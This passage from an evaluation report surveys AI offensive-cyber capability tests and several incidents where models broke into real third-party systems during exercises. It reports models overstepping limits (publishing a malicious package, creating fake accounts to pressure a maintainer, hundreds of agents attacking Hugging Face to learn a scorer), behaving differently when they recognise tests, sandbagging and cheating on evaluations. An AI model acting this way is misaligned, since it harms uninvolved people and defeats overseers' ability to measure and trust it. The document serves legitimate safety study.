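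On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence of how much the models helped. The laboratory trial in biology had the same problem.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without improving every later step. This may be because a chatbot can explain general ideas to anyone, but its help with later steps depends on how well participants can describe what they have just found on the target. Fewer people also reach the later questions, so any effect there is harder to detect.

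Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they compare only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with and without AI differed in skill as well as in access to AI.

Refusals slowed participants down as well. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of these people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much models helped with their safeguards on, which is probably less than they could have helped without them.

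RAND published those results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second study that made them look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, a scaffold that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. Human participants had worked on the challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to the agents and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

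The studies differed in at least two ways. The later study used newer models, and those models carried out the attacks themselves instead of advising someone. RAND could have separated the effects of these changes by running the 2025 models as agents, or by giving people the 2026 models as chatbots, but its published comparison includes neither test.

Other results suggest both changes mattered. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 80% time horizons for security tasks, much as METR does for software. In February 2026, the institute estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizons of models eight months apart would differ by a factor of about three, a substantial improvement with no person involved at either date.

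On the other hand, some 2025 models were capable agents. GPT-5, one of the models that RAND's participants consulted, broke through six of ten small simulated networks by itself in CAIBench. The challenges were different from RAND's, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an agent receives each error message immediately and can try something else within seconds, while a novice has to notice the error, copy it into a chat and understand the reply. Much of what RAND's participants found difficult was probably work that an agent can do without a person.

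Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. That seems likely, although researchers ran the agents and no novices took part in the retest. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

The first trial correctly measured how much 2025 chatbots helped people. Its results were very little reassurance about agents, because the participants were the bottleneck and an agent could do their part of the work. In biology, people have so far remained the bottleneck, except in laboratories where machines do the handling.

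### Attacks on simulated networks

RAND's challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. A more demanding test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt an attack with many steps. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started building its own ranges because public capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

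The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Anthropic had given this model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

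With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. Stronger evidence of improvement came from a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so we can't tell from its failure how well it could attack industrial equipment.

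As in the dictionary task, small differences in reliability per step lead to large differences in how often a model finishes a range. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any mistake ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that got each step right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%.

Success on isolated tasks didn't guarantee success on a long chain of them. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's collection of separate exercises on every attempt, with a tight token limit. On The Last Ones, it failed several attempts despite having 40 times as many tokens. The institute also found that performance on the ranges was still improving at the highest token budget it tried, so these results probably understate what the models could do.

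This range soon became too easy for newer models as well. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about seven months behind the leading models.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software when Mythos Preview attempted them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

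### A better-defended network

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route to the target. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

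Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The models had to work out much of what they needed to know during the attack. UK AISI describes them forming hypotheses about the defended systems, running experiments to test these, and building or repairing their own tools. None of its earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. A conventional knowledge test probably couldn't have predicted it, because the models needed knowledge about this particular network that wasn't in any textbook.

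Earlier tests of success would not have predicted the result very well either. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones and then failed Zero Energy on every attempt. The next generation of OpenAI's models succeeded every time. Anyone who had concluded from Sol's failures that secure networks were safe from AI would have been wrong within one model generation.

Zero Energy was still easier than many real targets. Its machines had automatic protection, but no security team watched the network and no person or AI responded to the attack. The institute had switched off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which UK AISI notes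 is unusual today.

OpenAI's safeguards were off too, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The results may still understate the models' abilities, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or an expert guiding the model might have made the attacks faster or more reliable.

AI systems scored much lower when researchers at Fudan University tested them on a different set of ranges, some of which did include defences. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Some systems altered their attacks to get past defensive software, but they also fell for decoys and left warning signs a defender could have noticed.

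Liu and colleagues also varied how much the systems knew about the target. At first, a system got only the address of a web application. With the fullest hints, it also learned which pages had flaws and the type of each flaw. On the network tasks, the hints included a network map and the specific weaknesses. Concrete hints raised the best system's scores to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks.

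This is unusually direct evidence of how much missing knowledge holds a model back. Supplying that knowledge doubled the success rate on web tasks and raised it by almost half inside the networks. Yet the best system failed two thirds of the web tasks even after the researchers told it where to look and what to look for. The missing knowledge was also about a particular target, while most quizzes test general security knowledge.

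### Finding a flaw and using it

To break in through faulty software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working attack. Epoch AI's review treats these as separate abilities. Finding a flaw often means reading code and recognising a mistake, so it resembles a knowledge test, although searching a large program thoroughly also takes many steps. Using the flaw is much closer to a goal-achievement test, because the attack either gains control of the program or fails.

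The review found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

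One of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, shows the separation especially well. It gives each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code from websites in the Chrome browser (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The model receives both the faulty version and the correction, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the benchmark's standard scaffold. The models' scores would probably have been much closer if the benchmark had asked only whether they understood the flaws.

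A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws and gives a model two hours for each. Mythos Preview built a working attack from the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string another way. Whether those 69 should count depends on the purpose of the test, as with other shortcuts in automatically scored tests.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. Outside researchers built the tests, and the ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's results and records. ExploitGym's standard setup switched off several defences, so not all the attacks that succeeded there would work on an up-to-date computer.

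Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just as organisations started using the model. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for these searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

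The most useful test case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and reported four more that turned out not to be real. That could mean the model was only slightly better than the earlier tools, or that hardly anything remained to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model may be better mainly at judging how serious a flaw is and raising fewer false alarms. Being able to build an attack helps with this, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

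Evaluators therefore need to define carefully what counts as a model "finding" a dangerous flaw. If a model only lists a hundred suspicious lines of code, a person may still need weeks to check them. A model that can also test whether those lines contain real flaws removes much of that work, which helps both a defender who wants to fix the flaws and an attacker who needs only one.

A similar pattern appears among later models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 well-defined exercises at least once. It completed an average of 59% of longer scenarios that required a whole attack, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 39% of those rated hard and none in the top category. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, so the human difficulty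 ratings were a poor guide to its performance.

### What attackers have done with it

All of these tests use targets that somebody prepared. Evidence about real criminals and hostile states comes from organisations that respond to attacks, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with models accessed through illegal resellers.

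The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than those by people without such tools, but not new. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than the goals behind them.

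If that description is right, these attackers needed a model that could do tedious work cheaply, such as checking thousands of systems for a forgotten password, more than one with rare knowledge. A knowledge test doesn't measure that, and a goal-achievement test does only if evaluators report time and money along with the success rate. According to The Decoder, a full-length attempt at a UK AISI range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Those attempts would be useful only if the cheaper model succeeded occasionally and nobody reacted to its failures.

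Evidence from real attacks also fits Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and using them. In early November, officials pointed to a surge in the number of flaws software makers were finding and fixing. The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The later report of more AI-assisted attacks is consistent with this, since those attacks relied on familiar weaknesses rather than the newly discovered flaws.

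In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected most threat groups to repurpose commercial and open models, which is what it now describes. It also expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps people find flaws and build attacks from them. Mythos Preview and its successors have clearly shown that ability in tests, but it doesn't yet account for the attacks that the NCSC reported in November.

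That is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger. Most attackers don't have the strongest models with their safeguards off, and the open models they can use are some months behind. If the seven-month lag also applied to harder ranges, open models that could solve Zero Energy would appear during 2027. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to the Zero Energy results on the day they came out.

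The agency's account is also incomplete because it can describe only attacks that somebody notices. It reports that today's automated tools are easy to detect and warns that future ones may not be. A range without defenders can't show whether a model can avoid detection, because conspicuous activity has no consequences there. Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations to include human defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, although they acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the result would depend on the defenders' skill.

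## What happens when a capable model misunderstands where it is?

Evaluators running security tests like UK AISI's assume that a model will attack only the network they built for it. In 2026, several models attacked other people's computers during tests of this kind. Some treated the real internet as a simulation. Others correctly identified the situation as a test and broke into an outside company to find out how the scoring worked. Evaluators therefore have reason to test a model's knowledge of its own situation separately from its knowledge of biology or computer security.

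### Measuring what a model knows about its situation

Early tests of situational awareness were question sets. The Situational Awareness Dataset, released in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions that test whether a model can recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, and tell whether a prompt comes from a test or an ordinary user. All the models in the original study beat chance, but even the best fell far short of people on some tasks.

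Later tests gave the model tasks to complete instead of questions to answer. In 2025, Google DeepMind built eleven tasks that require a model to reason about itself and its surroundings. Asking a mechanic who owns a generator doesn't show whether the mechanic would check before taking it apart. Similarly, a question to a model raises the subject, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have thought about it unprompted.

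Developers now also look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested, even when nobody has asked it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each test record, and a judge model scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

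### Four break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. The prompts described a fictional scenario and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

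In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model used the access this gave it to enter a security company's database. In another case, the exercise shut down the target of an internal research model of similar ability partway through. That model then searched more widely and broke into an unrelated organisation's system.

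Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit the exercise. A second configuration fault prevented it from quitting, and it then entered a third party's machine.

These models were wrong about different things. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The research model ran checks and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. The early Opus 4.6 never called anything simulated, but assumed the machines it found were part of the exercise.

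### How far the mistake explains the attacks

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

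That comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the prompt, which described an exercise without internet access and so gave good reason to expect a simulation. Anthropic also points out that many of its training environments are simulations. Suppose 99 of 100 of a model's past environments were simulated, and it now sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its odds of being on the real internet rise only from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

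Other behavior is harder to excuse. The researchers replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the prompt was the same and there were more signs that it was on the real internet.

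Even the model's own estimates didn't justify the attack. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. If 5% was accurate, a model that acted on such odds would attack a real organisation in about one of every 20 runs, just to retrieve a practice string.

When the researchers added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

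Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Further evidence that the company was real did not change this, since the model had already identified it as real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's mistaken belief that it had permission seems to have been a cause of its attack, while Mythos 5 would probably have gone ahead in many cases even with serious doubts that it was in a simulation.

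### Were the instructions at fault?

Some commentators think the models are getting too much of the blame. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, concludes from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents that containment matters more than the attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that none of these attacks would have happened without prompting. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's phrase, a "failure of operational security".

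The setup of the exercises helped the models reach real systems. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and none of its prompts stated which systems were off limits. The exercises also made it hard for the models to stop. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target.

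But UK AISI saw similar behaviour after connecting Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

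*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. A configuration mistake can explain how a model reached strangers' computers, but not why it carried on after saying that this would hurt someone.

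Clearer instructions would have helped, but perhaps not for long, and the original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

### Which test would have given warning?

A knowledge test would probably have been reassuring, because Mythos 5 could usually recognise a real system when somebody showed it the evidence and asked. But it didn't reliably reach that conclusion in the middle of a task, and often failed to act on it when it did.

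Goal-achievement tests did no better, since the incidents happened during them. None of the models appears to have retrieved its flag (the hidden string), so a program that checked only for the flag would have recorded some of the most dangerous runs as failures.

A model can be very wrong about where it is and still be very effective. Under the theorem linking goals and world models, a capable agent must know how its environment responds to its actions. But a real network and a perfect copy respond in the same way, so an agent can operate well in either without knowing which one it is in. In five places, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. This was correct as far as the task went, since the difference mattered only to people outside the exercise.

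To get a warning, Anthropic would have needed a test that scored how the model behaved while working on a task. It ran such tests before release, but none combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulated test that combines the two. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

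This test would very likely have singled out Mythos 5, but it might not have raised much alarm about the others. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than those of the newer models, yet Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had both broken into real systems. The exact ranking of the models may not mean much, because an automated auditor runs each scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

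The test also has a weakness that better scenarios can't entirely remove. Whenever a model did serious harm in this simulation, it correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. A well-behaved model might reasonably do things in a simulation that it would never do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems sensible, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification when the people were real.

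### Models that recognise a test

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure is much lower, at 43%, because it covers only cases in which recognition affected a choice. UK AISI's covers every case in which the model considered the possibility, even if this didn't change what it did.

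Recognition distorts a test of conduct only if the model behaves differently because of it. Let $r$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test. If $b_{\text{test}}$ is its rate of bad behaviour in those cases and $b_{\text{real}}$ is its rate in the rest, evaluators observe

$$b_{\text{observed}} = r\,b_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\,b_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Evaluators will observe a misbehavior rate of 0.4%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there will be close to 10%.

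An evaluation can also overstate the danger. If a model misbehaves in 30% of the cases it takes for a test, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and never misbehaves otherwise, it would show a misbehavior rate of about 29% in the evaluation but be harmless in practice. Anthropic's simulated exercise may include some of this error.

Evaluators therefore need to know $b_{\text{test}}$ and $b_{\text{real}}$ separately, but they mostly don't. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behave better than Mythos 5. Training may have improved, or the models may be more aware of being tested, and either could explain a lower rate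 of harmful actions.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Evaluators with that access can alter the internal activity associated with this recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

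The main worry in capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. On a knowledge test, it can choose wrong answers, as OpenAI's o3 once reasoned that it should. A clumsy attempt is easy to spot because guessing on 100 four-option questions produces about 25 correct answers and rarely fewer than 15. A score of 5 would suggest that the model recognized the correct answers and avoided them. A more careful model would aim for the score of a slightly weaker one. On a goal-achievement test, a model could pretend to get stuck, which would be hard to notice because honest failures vary so much.

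In December 2025, UK AISI published a study that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team, which didn't know which models these were, could not reliably identify them.

Sandbagging can hide an ability but can't create one, so a model's recognition that it is being tested mainly undermines low scores, which evaluators would like to use to rule out a danger. Cheating can make high scores unreliable too, and UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

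### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 knew they were in a test, and this gave them a reason to attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 were exchanging messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95% ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

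The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. These counts are rough, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully and the two motives were often hard to separate.

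Hundreds of agents attacked a real company largely because they were wrong about how they would be graded. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. They had already worked out the answers another way, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to examine their records and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

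The agents were right about the facts that should have stopped them. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely limited what they did. One agent noted that the target was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### When better understanding lowers the risk

These cases don't show that models consistently become safer, or more dangerous, as they understand their situation better. Telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission prevented most of the harm, but giving Mythos 5 more evidence that its target was real prevented very little. OpenAI's agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had been told how the scorer worked, but only because they could then have cheated without the attack.

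Whether better situational awareness makes a model safer depends largely on how the model acts on what it learns. A model that stops whenever it learns that a target is real becomes safer, while one that puts a passing score above everything else becomes better at getting that score.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training can change this response. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the break-ins easy, so that it would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating, did so in 38% of runs. The variant presumably understood the situation about as well as the ordinary Opus 4.8, so the difference probably came from what its training had rewarded. As in the other simulations, some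 models may have held back because they recognised a test.

It also matters which facts a model knows about its situation. Knowing who owns a system, or who would be hurt, gives a model a reason to hold back and gives a badly behaved model little advantage. But a model that knows how a scorer works, or whether anyone is watching, can use that knowledge mainly to behave differently when it could get away with it. Developers presumably want models to have the first kind of knowledge without the second, which is difficult because a model that is good at recognizing real systems will usually also be good at recognizing fake ones.

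A high score for situational awareness is ambiguous by itself. Evaluators can learn more by changing one fact about the situation, such as who owns a system or whether the operator has given permission, and checking whether the model changes its actions as well as its answers.

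## Can a cheap test of knowledge stand in for a test of success?

Testing whether a model can achieve a goal costs far more than asking it questions. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single programming task from SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. A graduate-level science question costs less than a cent. If cheap questions reliably predicted success, evaluators could save the expensive tests for the models that most need them.

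CAIBench compared only four models' results on security quizzes and attacks. Other researchers have looked for a relationship across dozens of models, usually with a rank correlation. The correlation is +1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### Why nearly all scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as closely (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a mean correlation of 0.79 on a July 2026 leaderboard, among 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A single number per model, which researchers often call general ability, captured 79% of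 the variation in scores.

The pattern is strong enough to predict missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. It uses a model's scores on five of the benchmarks to predict its scores on the others, with a median error of 3.93 points. Three of the five consist of academic questions, one of programming-contest problems and one of abstract puzzles. None of the five requires long work with tools, but many of the predicted benchmarks do. This is probably the best evidence that cheap tests can replace expensive ones.

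Epoch AI offers two explanations for general ability in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Scores would rise together in either world, but in the contingent one they would stop rising together as soon as a developer put much more work into one skill than the others.

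Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After general ability, the next largest pattern in its data separated models that were good at agent tasks from models that were good at mathematics and vision. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent end and GPT-5 was at the other, which fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. The pattern was only borderline significant. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence that skills don't all improve by themselves.

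### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose a college tests apprentice mechanics from all five years of its course. Exam marks and success at repairs both rise with each year of training, so they correlate strongly. But the exam may be a poor guide to which of two final-year apprentices is better at repairs, and cramming for it won't make an apprentice better at them.

Release dates play the same role for AI models. Epoch AI warns that tests covering models released years apart tend to show inflated correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between two tests, and $r_{xd}$ and $r_{yd}$ are their correlations with release date, the correlation that remains after accounting for date is

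$$r_{xy \cdot d} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

If two tests correlate at 0.79 and release date accounts for half of the variation in each (a correlation with date of about 0.71), the correlation between the tests after controlling for date is 0.58. One test would then explain about a third of the variation in the other among models of the same age, compared with over 60% among all models.

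These numbers are plausible. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in general ability. Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other 11 benchmarks on the leaderboard. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, but release timing and scale alone explained 46%. The 11 included the other three work and tool-use benchmarks, so the 77% doesn't measure how well knowledge alone predicts success.

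A new model may also break the pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by predicting scores for 27 newly released models from earlier data and five of each model's own scores. The median error rose only to 4.83 points, so most new models follow the pattern fairly closely. But half of the predictions missed by more than that, and the median doesn't show the rare, large misses that evaluators of dangerous capabilities care most about.

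By February 2026, UK AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for models' horizons on computer security tasks from eight months to 4.7. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Those trends came from tests of success in the same field, and a forecast from general knowledge questions would have had even less information about attacks.

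### Knowledge, success and conduct

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a different use of stand-ins, asking whether one agent-safety benchmark could replace another when a developer chooses a model. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They also combined each model's scores on MMLU and GPQA, two sets of academic multiple-choice questions, into a single measure of knowledge.

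Across 20 models, this measure had a correlation of +0.60 with success on τ²-bench. The models had to complete 40 retail customer-service tasks by talking to a simulated customer, and a program checked the outcome. If this correlation is right, the more knowledgeable of two randomly chosen models would do better on these tasks roughly 70% of the time. But with only 20 models, a standard approximation puts the true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

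Across 21 models, knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with a measure of agentic misalignment. A higher score on this measure means safer behaviour, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. The score came from 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

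This second result is weak. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so there may be no relationship. When Wang and colleagues added 19 more models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. Among the added models alone, it was +0.07.

The difference between the two correlations is better established than the second correlation by itself. On the 20 models with both scores, the correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Knowledge was clearly a better guide to how well these models did their jobs than to whether they behaved safely. The researchers didn't repeat the customer-service test on the larger group, so they couldn't check the difference there.

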